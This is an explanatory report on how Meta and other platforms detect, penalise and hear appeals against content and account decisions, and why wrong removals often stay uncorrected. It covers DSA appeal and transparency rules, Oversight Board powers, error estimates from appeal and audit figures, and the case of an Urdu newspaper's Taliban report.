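# Why admitted errors in automated enforcement often go uncorrected, and what AI agents need in order to correct theirs

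## What automated enforcement is and what a full correction involves

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect supposed breaches of rules and penalise people for them, with little or no human review first. Organisations use it to remove posts, close accounts, raise debts and refuse claims. In October 2020, software at Facebook (now Meta) removed a user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, written for that month's "pink month" awareness campaign. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Oversight Board, an outside body it had set up to review its content decisions, alerted it to the mistake. The company then argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board took the case anyway, holding that it was enough that the user and the company had disagreed when the user ran out of appeals. It also called the harm irreversible, because the post had been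 missing for the whole campaign.

### How a platform detects, penalises and hears appeals

EU law requires Meta to describe its methods, and its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists three main kinds of detection. Rate limits cap how fast an account can post or do other things, which catches bots. Matching software compares new links, text, images, audio and video with a match bank of items that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes anything identical or nearly so. One mistaken entry can therefore take down many innocent copies. Classifiers are machine-learning models that estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Depending on the result, the software leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it, or sends it to a human reviewer. Unlike matching, a classifier can catch a kind of violation that nobody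 has seen before, but it can also be wrong about a post that no person has looked at.

Between January and June 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million unpaid posts and other items in the EU. Software made 19.3 million of those removals, or 81%. The share varied widely by rule. It was over 99% for spam but only about 11% for violence and incitement, where context matters more. Facebook also terminated 108.7 million accounts in the same months, 97% of them automatically.

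Removal is often only the first penalty. Meta may also block certain features, stop payments, disable the account or add a strike, a mark against the account that counts towards heavier penalties. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. After two user reports, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules. Meta then removed the picture, applied a severe strike and a feature limit, and disabled the account. The Board has not yet decided whether Meta was right. If Meta was wrong, a full correction would mean restoring the picture and the account, and removing the strike and the feature limit.

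The user then gets a notice and, if the decision is eligible, can appeal by asking the organisation to review its own decision. Meta's *Appealed content* explains that the company looks at the post again and makes a new decision about whether it follows the rules. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025 to decide complaints from users whose content or accounts it had acted against. That figure includes both waiting and review time, so it doesn't show how thorough the reviews were. A user who loses may still be able to appeal to the Oversight Board.

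Appeals also alert Meta to possible errors in its detection tools. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and human reviewers check the results. After launch, the company tracks how many people appeal and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate by re-reviewing the entry in the match bank or sending a sample of the classifier's recent decisions to human labellers. Mistakes that affect people who do not appeal won't trigger this kind of investigation. Meta says it also audits random samples of decisions, which would not depend on appeals.

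A false positive is a penalty for something that broke no rule, and a false negative is a real breach that the system misses. With a given classifier, a platform can usually reduce one only by allowing more of the other, because it does so by changing the score at which the software acts. This report concerns failures to correct false positives. A prominent false positive came before the 2026 US midterm elections, when Meta removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technological glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. They also said it was unclear why the account was missing from cross-check, a programme that lets Meta list important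 civic accounts so that a human reviews any decision against them first.

### The six steps of a full correction

Restoring a post undoes only part of what a wrong decision did. A full correction takes six steps, and it can stall after any of them.

1. Admit the error. The organisation states that its own decision was wrong. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) the company disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. Meta did not add how many posts the bug affected or whether it had restored them. It may well have done so, but the disclosure ends at the admission.

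2. Reverse the decision. Someone changes the system so that the post or the account is back. The breast cancer post got this far in December 2020, two months too late for its purpose.

3. Repair the consequences. The organisation lifts strikes, gives back lost access, cancels debts and makes good lost income. In a case about a post in Urdu on a terrorist organisation, which Meta's rules allowed as reporting, Meta restored the post, reversed the strike and lifted the restrictions on the account, though only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. The post had earlier sat unread in a queue for suspected mistakes, to which Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers. The repair helped one user, while any other low-priority Urdu post in the queue faced the same shortage.

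4. Extend the correction to the same cases. The organisation finds other decisions that share the mistake, including those that nobody appealed. Meta does this for copies: where it has wrongly removed many posts of the same content, one person's appeal is enough to restore them all, according to Meta's *Restored content* (2022). If the work ends there, the classifier or the reviewers' instruction behind the removals is still in use, and a slightly different post can go down next week for the same reason.

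5. Fix the cause. Engineers retrain the classifier or delete the bad entry, or managers rewrite the instruction. After the breast cancer case the Board asked Meta to improve its detection of images with text laid over them. It separately asked for a continuous audit of a representative sample of automated removals, so that Meta would find and reverse other mistakes. Meta answered the two requests together and reported better image detection. The Board considers that the company never addressed the audit.

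6. Check that all of this happened. Somebody measures whether the posts are back, whether the penalties are gone and whether the error has become rarer. Meta's random audits may do some of this. But when the Board asked the company to explain how it measures accuracy in enforcing its rules on dangerous organisations, Meta declined to publish its methods. The audits may be good ones, and nobody outside the company can tell.

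These steps don't always happen in order. A company can restore a post without admitting an error, and an engineer may fix a bug before anyone has counted the people it affected. The second step is the easiest to track because restored posts are easy to count, and most published figures are counts of restorations.

### When a restored post is evidence of a mistake

Those counts need careful interpretation because a post can be restored, or a user can win an appeal, for any of several largely unrelated reasons.

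The plainest case is an admitted error, a decision that the organisation itself has said was wrong. The Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) describes two Facebook users who shared a statement from a legal Ethiopian political party about the return of its head office. Meta removed both posts under its rules on dangerous organisations. After the Board raised the appeals, Meta determined that the posts referred to the party and not to a similarly named armed group on its list. It concluded that its original decisions were incorrect, so the facts are no longer in dispute.

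An outside ruling is a finding by an independent body that a decision was wrong, whether or not the organisation agrees. It is good evidence of error where the body has seen the post and the rule. Often it has not. A default decision is a ruling for the user made because the platform did not supply the material needed for review, and it establishes that the platform failed to cooperate, which is a different fault from misjudging the post. The difference is large in practice. As Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report, one European dispute body issued over 7,000 default decisions and about 3,000 in which it could see the content; in those 3,000 it sided with the user 59% of the time. At another body, User Rights, the platform's decision failed in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings but in 72.1% of those with a substantive review. (Eder and Russo work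 for User Rights, though it is hard to see how the lower figure flatters it.)

Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". It removes posts with links it believes to be malicious and may restore them once the link is harmless, so the removal may have been right at the time. It also lifts penalties in exchange for training. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, over 2.1 million Facebook users had a strike and any resulting restrictions removed by completing an educational exercise. In the attached survey, more than 35% of the Facebook respondents said that Meta had misunderstood their post. Some of them were presumably right, and their cases would then be false positives that ended without anyone calling them errors.

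### What the EU Digital Services Act requires

Much of the public evidence exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that has set duties for online services since 2022. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force, and a March 2026 correction does not change the English wording. Four of its articles matter most here. The account below follows the adopted text published by the Council of the EU.

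Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes content, restricts payments, or suspends the service or the account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision, and how the user can contest the decision. The duty applies only if the service has the user's contact details, and it does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content.

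Article 20 covers appeals, which the Act calls internal complaints. Platforms must accept them free of charge for at least six months after telling the user of the decision. People who reported content can complain too, so the article also covers false negatives. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". It must give reasons for the outcome, and it may not decide solely by automated means, so appropriately qualified staff must supervise. Users can also contest decisions to suspend an account or cut off its earnings, so the article covers some of the penalties that follow a removal. It does not require platforms to make up for what the user lost in the meantime, or to look for other users with the same complaint. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*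 (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed.

Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to a body certified by a national regulator. The body must be independent of the platforms, including financially, and must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, and the user can still go to court at any stage. Eder and colleagues count nine certified bodies in eight countries. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and in the year to March 2026 it accepted cases about suspended accounts as well as removed posts (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

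Article 24 requires platforms to publish the number of disputes that went to dispute bodies, the outcomes, the median time they took, and the share in which the platform implemented the body's decision. Platforms must also send their decisions and statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. Article 15 requires them to report the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Neither article requires a platform to count the strikes it lifted after a reversal, or the identical decisions it went back and found. Articles 20, 21 and 24 exempt most micro and small enterprises.

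### What binds Meta at the Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board and funds it through a trust. The Board chooses which appeals to hear, favouring those with the greatest potential to guide future decisions. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, compares it with the EU's dispute bodies and finds that they differ in how they decide, what redress they offer and how legitimate they are. For users, the Board can bind Meta but hears very few people. The dispute bodies take eligible cases as they come, but their decisions do not bind the platform.

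The Oversight Board has only narrow powers to bind Meta. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), it can order the company to allow or remove a piece of content, or to change a designation such as the one behind a warning screen. Meta must comply within seven days (Oversight Board, 2025) unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also look for "identical content with parallel context", but it has to act on what it finds only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board asks for better detection or an audit through recommendations, which do not bind Meta, although the company must respond publicly within 60 days. Of the six steps, the Board can therefore compel a reversal and start an extension that Meta may decline to complete, but it can only recommend a fix to the cause.

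The Board may issue a summary decision, a short form of ruling, when Meta concludes that it acted wrongly in a case under consideration and reverses itself. A panel decides the case without public comments or a vote of the full Board. The Oromo decision is one example. Summary decisions set no precedent, but the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists them as binding, like standard and expedited decisions. They are useful as evidence because each records an error that Meta has acknowledged, often with a note on earlier recommendations that might have prevented it.

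For a long time, the Oversight Board could not review account bans. Its bylaws limit ordinary appeals to individual posts, photos, videos and comments, and they require appellants to have an active Facebook or Instagram account. In the Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a member describes constant pleas during that time from people whose accounts Meta had disabled, some of whom had lost a livelihood or all their photographs. Meta then invited the Board to review one account as a pilot. Meta also referred the Romanian case, announced on 2 December 2026, to the Board; the account's owner had not appealed.

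## Estimating uncorrected errors from published appeal figures

The complaint and reversal counts that platforms publish under the DSA are the natural starting point for estimating how many wrong decisions still stand, but they aren't enough on their own. Facebook's EU report for January to June 2025 is detailed enough to show how much can be estimated from them.

### Reading an appeal table

The table lists the penalties Meta imposed on Facebook in those six months, the appeals it received, and the penalties it lifted after an appeal. "Posts" includes comments and other unpaid content. The percentages are calculated from Meta's counts.

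| Penalty | Imposed | Appeals | Lifted after appeal | Appeals ÷ penalties | Lifted ÷ appeals | Lifted ÷ penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Account closed | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Marketplace listing removed | 10,088,825 | 141,491 | 11,558 | 1.4% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Earnings from a post restricted | 893,650 | 52,535 | 19,168 | 5.9% | 36% | 2.1% |

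Users appealed a little over 9% of the 786,034 removed posts, and 35% of those appeals succeeded. Meta's overturn rate, the share of decisions later reversed, could therefore truthfully be given as 35% by a critic or about 3% by Meta. An overturn rate means very little unless readers know whether it is a share of all decisions or only of the appealed ones.

The figures for accounts look much better, but 98% of the closures fall into one category, which Meta calls account integrity. It presumably consists mostly of fake accounts, whose owners rarely complain, and users appealed fewer than 3% of these closures. The other 2.4 million closures were for fraud and all other reasons. Users appealed 40% of those, won 32% of the appeals and got back roughly one closed account in eight, compared with 0.8% overall.

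The columns don't describe exactly the same decisions either. Meta warns that some complaints concern penalties from an earlier period, and that some restorations result from complaints counted in an earlier report. In principle, restorations in a category could exceed complaints. If removals are steady, the late complaints and restorations from one half-year roughly offset those that fall into the next. If removals are falling, complaints left over from the busier period make the appeal rate look too high. That may have happened here, because Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would remove less. A cleaner method would follow all the removals from one week until the time for appealing ran out.

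### The errors that nobody appealed

Subtracting the appeals from the removals leaves about 21.5 million posts that Meta took down and nobody contested. Some share of those removals was wrong. Call it *u*. Suppose for simplicity that every successful appeal marks a real error and that Meta was right to refuse all the others. Then the error rate for all removals is:

overall error rate = (0.095 × 0.35) + (0.905 × *u*)

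The appeal table gives a first term of about 3.3% but does not constrain *u*, which has nearly ten times the weight. The next table shows the results for *u* at 1%, 5% and 10%, and includes the same calculation for the 104.9 million account closures that nobody appealed.

| Share of unappealed decisions that are wrong | Wrong post removals left standing | Share of wrong post removals reversed | Wrong account closures left standing | Share of wrong account closures reversed |
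|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 215,000 | 78% | 1.0 million | 45% |
| 5% | 1.1 million | 42% | 5.2 million | 14% |
| 10% | 2.2 million | 27% | 10.5 million | 8% |

So the appeal system catches most of Facebook's mistakes about posts if *u* is 1%, but misses most of them if *u* is 10%. For accounts, even the lowest assumed value of *u* implies that about a million wrong closures remain in place, because Facebook closes so many accounts. But 1% may well be too high for accounts, since so many of the closed ones are fake.

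The 35% from the appeals is almost certainly too high for the removals that nobody contested, where it would mean about 7.5 million wrong removals. Someone who has just posted a thousand copies of an advert knows why it disappeared, and has less reason to appeal than someone who posted a holiday photo.

But people with a good case also stay silent. They may not notice that an old comment has gone, or may expect nobody to read their appeal. Someone whose account has been closed can't use Facebook while the appeal runs, and may prefer to open a new account. The procedure can also put people off. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes a preliminary finding that Meta had not given users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions. These reasons suggest that *u* is below 35%, but they don't help to choose between 1%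 and 10%, because Meta would have published the same appeal figures in either case.

The calculation also assumes that Meta's refusals were all correct, which is generous to Meta. According to the European Commission, outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. The users in those disputes were unusually persistent, so the percentage doesn't apply to all refused appeals, but some of the refusals were clearly mistakes too.

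### What a random audit can settle

A random audit selects cases by chance, so its results don't depend on who appeals. Suppose Meta drew 2,000 of the unappealed removals at random and its reviewers found 100 of them wrong. The estimate for *u* would be 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. Across all 21.5 million unappealed removals, that is between 0.9 and 1.3 million wrong removals, enough to rule out both the 1% and the 10% rows of the table. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of removals, so an audit like this would take little extra work for a company that already employs thousands of reviewers.

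In a simple sample, nearly 1,000 of the 2,000 posts would be spam and perhaps two would be violent or graphic content, so the auditor needs to sample each rule separately. Meta does something similar, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). It estimates precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules, for each kind of violation. It then multiplies each error rate by the number of removals of that kind and adds up the results. Where it has too few samples for one kind, it uses the rate for the next broader group.

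Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label each item in samples of removed content as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. The measure covers most, but not yet all, of the company's enforcement against content under its Community Standards.

Meta first published results for the third quarter of 2025, when worldwide precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes this as about one mistaken removal in ten. It also gives the mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which sounds far more reassuring but again differs only in the base. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reported that the company counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. By the end of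 the first half of 2026, precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

These audits allow a rough check on the scenarios. If 9% to 10% of the 23.8 million posts removed in the EU were mistakes, Meta wrongly removed 2.1 to 2.4 million posts. It restored 0.8 million after appeals. That would leave about 1.4 to 1.6 million wrong removals in place, so Meta would have corrected a little over a third of its errors at best. This estimate falls between the 5% and 10% rows of the scenario table.

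The check is crude. It applies a worldwide rate from a later period to the EU, where the mix of removals may differ, and Meta itself avoids multiplying an overall rate by a total in this way. If Meta's sample already leaves out restored posts, subtracting them again makes the remainder too small. Still, the result is a better guide than any estimate from appeals alone. No equivalent check exists for closed accounts, because the published precision figures measure only content.

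The audits are also imperfect because labellers make mistakes. When real errors are rare, even a few bad labels inflate the error count. If 5% of removals are wrong and labellers misjudge 2% of posts in each direction, the measured error rate will be 6.8%. Changes in labelling can also look like changes in enforcement. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's estimates of how much nudity and graphic violence people saw went up, and Meta attributed this largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. Similar changes may explain some of Instagram's improvement from 87% to 92%.

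The choice of labeller also matters. Meta has begun to use AI tools to measure how common violating content is. If it also used them to measure precision, the labelling tool and the tool being tested might make the same mistakes, and the audit would miss the errors that most needed finding.

Finally, the labellers apply Meta's rules, so a removal that follows a bad rule counts as correct. Appeals have the same limitation. It affects nearly everything that platforms remove, since they made 99% of their EU moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms and conditions.

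### What a very high success rate means

The 35% for posts is an average over rules that have little in common. The table shows six of these rules, again from Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU.

| Rule | Posts removed | Appeals ÷ removals | Restored ÷ appeals | Restored ÷ removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
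| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 17.6% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |

Meta restored about 2.5% of removals after appeals under both its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules, even though cybersecurity had by far the highest appeal success rate of any category and hateful conduct had the lowest. Users appealed very few cybersecurity removals and won nearly every time, while they appealed hateful conduct removals often and usually lost. The appeal figures alone are not enough to tell which rule Meta enforces more accurately.

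A 94% success rate can have several causes. The tool may be making mistakes, for instance because a list of dangerous links includes a harmless site. The facts may have changed, as when a link Meta blocked as malicious has since become safe. Or Meta may approve these appeals generously because restoring such a post carries little risk. Some of the 38,730 restorations may also come from appeals filed before January, which would raise the percentage.

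Whatever the cause, the figure is a good reason to investigate. When almost everyone who appeals wins, the review does little except delay restoration, and people who didn't appeal are still waiting. Nobody appealed about 1.5 million of the cybersecurity removals. If 1% of those were wrong, about 15,000 posts were wrongly removed, and if the appealed cases were typical, the number is 1.4 million. An engineer could narrow this range in an afternoon by checking a sample of the blocked links. If links had since become safe, Meta could restore the posts without waiting for appeals.

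A low success rate is also hard to interpret. The 12% for hateful conduct could mean that Meta removes the right posts and that people who post abuse tend to appeal anyway. It could also mean that the second reviewer works from the same instruction as the first and repeats the same misreading. Users who object to the rule itself will lose however carefully the reviewer reads the post.

Such rates also don't transfer from one service to another, even within one company. In the first half of 2025, software made 49% of the removals for hateful conduct on Facebook. On Instagram it made 89%, according to counts in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). For violence and incitement, the shares were 11% on Facebook and 61% on Instagram. The two services may word a rule the same way, but they apply it through different processes and probably make different mistakes.

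### Why Meta's overturn rates don't match

Meta also publishes an automation overturn rate, the percentage of items penalised by automated means that it later restored. For the first half of 2025, it reports an overall rate of 4.1% and separate rates for the 24 official EU languages, ranging from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the overall rate and the language rates must measure different things.

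The overall 4.1% covers automated penalties on both Facebook and Instagram, while the rates by language cover only unpaid content on Facebook. The overall figure probably includes many items that Meta rarely restores and that have no obvious language, such as bulk spam, though Meta doesn't break it down. Because the two populations differ, comparing 4.1% with the 18.5% for German doesn't show that German speakers fare four times worse than average.

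Even the Facebook figures alone are hard to reconcile. Software removed 19.3 million posts in the EU in those six months. If all of them were in one of the 24 languages, Meta would have restored over 1.1 million even at the lowest overturn rate, 5.9%. It restored only 786,034 after complaints, and that includes posts that humans had removed. So either Meta restored several hundred thousand posts without a complaint, or the language table omits a large part of the removals. Both are plausible, because the definition of the overturn rate doesn't require an appeal, and many posts are just an image or a link.

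Overturn rates are also a poor basis for ranking languages by accuracy. Meta lists no reviewers for Irish, three for Estonian and 3,045 for Spanish, across Facebook and Instagram. The overturn rates are 6.3% for Irish, 6.4% for Estonian and 20.6% for Spanish. The software may be unusually good at Irish, but it seems at least as likely that fewer mistakes come to light when the company has nobody assigned to read the language. Maltese doesn't fit that explanation, since it has one reviewer and the highest overturn rate of all.

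Meta warns that not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored. Restoring a post that Meta was right to remove raises the overturn rate, while an error that nobody appeals, or that a reviewer confirms, usually leaves it unchanged. These distortions work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The cut-off date also distorts the rate. Meta counted reversals only up to the end of July 2025, so it had seven months to reverse a removal from 1 January but only one month to reverse one from 30 June, although the law gives users at least six months to complain. Meta calls the rate a "directionally approximate indicator of accuracy", which is about right for tracking one tool over time, but the rate is too weak to use as an estimate of how many people Meta has wrongly penalised.

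### Comparing platforms

Facebook's reversal rate for appealed post removals is 35%, close to the Commission's overall rate of 30% for appealed decisions. But the overall rate covers every kind of penalty. Including Facebook's account closures along with its post removals lowers its rate to 27%, slightly below the overall rate.

Each platform also chose its own format and categories until a common template took effect in July 2025. Platforms published the first reports in that format in February 2026, and most of the largest services published another in August, as listed in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

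*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard) compiles complaint figures for the second half of 2025 from the machine-readable reports of the largest services. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39% of them. TikTok reversed 46% of 15.4 million, YouTube 10% of 7.0 million and Snapchat 12% of about 131,000. Shopping services had far higher reversal rates, with 67% at Amazon, 90% at Google Shopping and 94% at SHEIN. Sellers may often win by supplying a missing document or correcting the listing, in which case the original removal was not a mistake.

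Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes, so the 39% figure excludes them. Depending on those outcomes, the true share for all the services together could be from 28% to 56%.

The DSA template also covers the precision of platforms' automated tools. This is closer to a self-graded error rate than the reversal rate, which Maynard calls the closest thing the DSA offers. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the precision values for the same half-year. They imply that about 2% of what TikTok's tools flagged was wrong, compared with 6% at Snapchat and 14% for users' content on YouTube. The platforms rank in the opposite order by the share of appealed decisions they reversed, with TikTok's share the largest and YouTube's the smallest.

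The YouTube figures are especially odd because users won only 10% of appeals, although 14% of automated decisions were supposedly wrong. People who appeal should be right more often than a random user whose video was removed. YouTube may be refusing too many appeals. It may also receive many hopeless ones, as it suspended a great many users for complaints it considered unfounded. Or the two figures may cover different kinds of decision, since complaints can also concern advertising and penalties that a human imposed. Whatever the explanation, a low reversal rate doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes.

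### How reliable the reports are

All of these numbers come from the platforms. Meta cautions in its report that the data are new and voluminous, that it doesn't generally use such figures to run its products, and that the data may still contain inaccuracies.

According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the new template uses the same categories as the public database of moderation decisions, so that anyone can look for mismatches between the reports and the database. Trujillo and colleagues did so for eight large social media platforms, using all 630 million statements of reasons that the platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

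The most basic test compared the number of decisions in each platform's report with the number in the database. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, Facebook had 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database, a gap of about 7%. TikTok had 259 million in its report and 169 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million decisions about users' content, but fewer than 200,000 appeared in the database. X reported 21 million, and none appeared there. An appeal rate for YouTube that used the database count as its denominator would therefore be far too high.

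The two sources also disagree about automation, which matters for any claim about automated errors. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation but made practically all of them on the day the user posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

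Accuracy figures can also mislead. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% (the share of flagged posts that broke the rules) and a recall of 52% (the share of real violations that the tools caught). All three can be true at once. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules, and the tools catch 52 of them and wrongly flag two other posts. That is 50 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, which rounds to 100% accuracy even though the tools missed nearly half of the violations. Accuracy is close to useless here because almost all posts follow the rules, so a tool that never removed anything would score 99.9%.

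The 96% is also higher than the 91% from Meta's audits, which are worldwide and cover removals by human reviewers as well as by software. The choice between the two figures greatly changes the estimate of uncorrected errors. A precision of 96% implies 4 mistakes per 100 removals, and 91% implies 9. For the 23.8 million posts that Facebook removed in the EU, that would be about 952,000 mistakes at 96% and 2.14 million at 91%. After the 786,034 restorations, some 170,000 wrong removals would remain at 96% and nearly 1.4 million at 91%.

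Trujillo and colleagues advise caution when comparing platforms, and their scores show where it is most needed. On a scale from 1 to 5, Facebook and Instagram scored 4.3 for their database entries and 4.7 for their reports, among the best results. X also scored 4.7 for its report but received the minimum of 1 for its database entries, perhaps because separate teams prepare the two.

Even good scores don't show that the appeal figures are accurate. The statements in the database don't link to a particular post or user, so an outsider can't trace a removal to its appeal. A researcher can compare Facebook's count of removals with the database, but has to trust Meta's number of successful appeals.

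## How a wrong decision comes to be admitted

Audits and bug reports turn up some wrong decisions, but an organisation usually admits a particular mistake only after somebody objects to it. To object, that person has to know that the post or account is gone and why, and be able to appeal. The appeal must reach a reviewer who can read the language, understands the context and has the authority to disagree with the first decision. If any of this fails, the error stays in place, even though nobody at the organisation chose to leave it there.

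Meta's notices to users have improved over the years. By the end of 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022*, Meta was telling more users which specific policy it had applied and had finished a worldwide rollout of messages explaining whether a person or software had made the decision. Access to appeals was less consistent. In January 2023 Meta announced that people in the EU, the UK and India would soon be able to appeal eligible decisions by its internal specialist teams, which handle cases escalated to Meta's own staff instead of outside contractors. Many users evidently could not appeal these decisions before.

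A reviewer's authority is harder to see from outside. For example, Meta lets people post footage of non-consensual touching to raise awareness of sexual harassment, but the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) notes that this exception applies only on escalation. An ordinary reviewer who recognises such a post can't use the exception to restore it. Meta can also make an exception for a newsworthy post that breaks a rule. The Oversight Board reported that in the first three quarters of 2021, Meta did this 17 times for violent and graphic content, while removing more than 90 million items under the same rule. Someone whose case depends on an exception like this can lose an appeal even when the reviewer has followed every instruction correctly.

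### A newspaper's report on the Taliban

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes a failed appeal in unusual detail. On 20 January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women in March. Another user opened the form to report the post but never finished. Opening the form triggered a classifier, which flagged the post as possibly breaking Meta's rules on dangerous organisations and sent it to a human reviewer. The reviewer, who spoke Urdu, decided that it praised the Taliban and removed it the same day. Meta then gave both the newspaper's page and its administrator a standard strike and a severe one, and blocked the administrator from some features.

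The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer also found that the post broke the rules. Meta's software then placed it in a queue called High-Impact False Positive Override, or HIPO, which is meant to catch mistaken removals. The software gives each post in the queue a priority score based on how sensitive or topical the subject is, how likely it is that the removal was a mistake, how many people the post would probably have reached, and who posted it. Reviewers check as many posts as they have capacity for. This post had been viewed about 300 times, which probably kept its score down, and nobody reviewed it again.

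The Board thought a news outlet's report on a matter of such public interest should have scored high enough. But Meta looked at the post again only after the Board selected the case. It then decided the post was permissible reporting and restored it on 25 February, 36 days after removing it.

In mid-2022, some months after the post was restored, Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for this queue, and they also worked on other tasks. Without knowing the length of the queue, we can't tell how many more Meta would have needed.

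The shortage explains why the queue failed but not why the appeal failed, because both reviewers could read the post. Meta told the Oversight Board that it did not know why they had made the wrong decision. Reviewers record which rule a post broke but don't have to record their reasons.

The Board found a likely explanation in the reviewers' instructions. These defined praise as content that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group, and an announcement that girls can go back to school arguably does that. Meta's rules also allowed people to report on such groups, but the instructions did not define reporting. Meta told reviewers to remove a post if the user's intention was unclear, and preferred them not to infer it from context. With more Urdu-speaking reviewers, the newspaper would have got another review of its post, but a third reviewer working from the same instructions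 could easily have agreed with the first two.

It was also harder for the newspaper to know the rule. In December 2021 Meta had changed the US English version to state that it removes posts by default when the intention is unclear. Meta aimed to translate such changes within six weeks, but five months later the Urdu version still lacked this one, so someone reading it would not have known how important it was to make a post's purpose explicit.

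Meta's cross-check system once covered the newspaper's page, but the page lost this protection when Meta changed the system. Some news outlets were on a list that guaranteed a review by Meta's own employees before any removal. The Board thought the post would probably have stayed up if this newspaper had been on that list.

The Board recommended that Meta rewrite the instructions, measure how accurately reviewers apply the exception for reporting, adjust the priority score and add reviewers to the queue in all languages. The measurement seems especially important because, if reviewers don't write down their reasons, Meta can't easily tell whether two people made the same careless mistake or its instructions led both to the wrong answer. The Board also asked what percentage of removals under these rules Meta restores on appeal or second review, and got only a partial answer.

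### What changes when the Board raises a case

Meta often reverses its decisions when it re-examines cases shortlisted by the Oversight Board's selection committee. In 2022, according to the Board, Meta concluded that its original decision had been wrong in 32 of 50 shortlisted cases (64%). From October 2020 to the end of 2021, it reached that conclusion in 51 of 130 (39%).

Since 2023 the Board has published some of these reversals as summary decisions. The two Ethiopian posts from the February 2026 decision show that Meta can reverse itself with little prompting. Meta had confused the Oromo Liberation Front, a political party, with a similarly named armed group, although the difference was on public record. Ethiopia took the party off its terrorist list in 2018. An armed faction that had split from the party refused to disarm, and the authorities designated it a terrorist organisation in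 2021. The users pointed out in their appeals to the Board that the party was legally registered and that the national electoral board recognised it. Meta agreed after the Board brought the cases to its attention.

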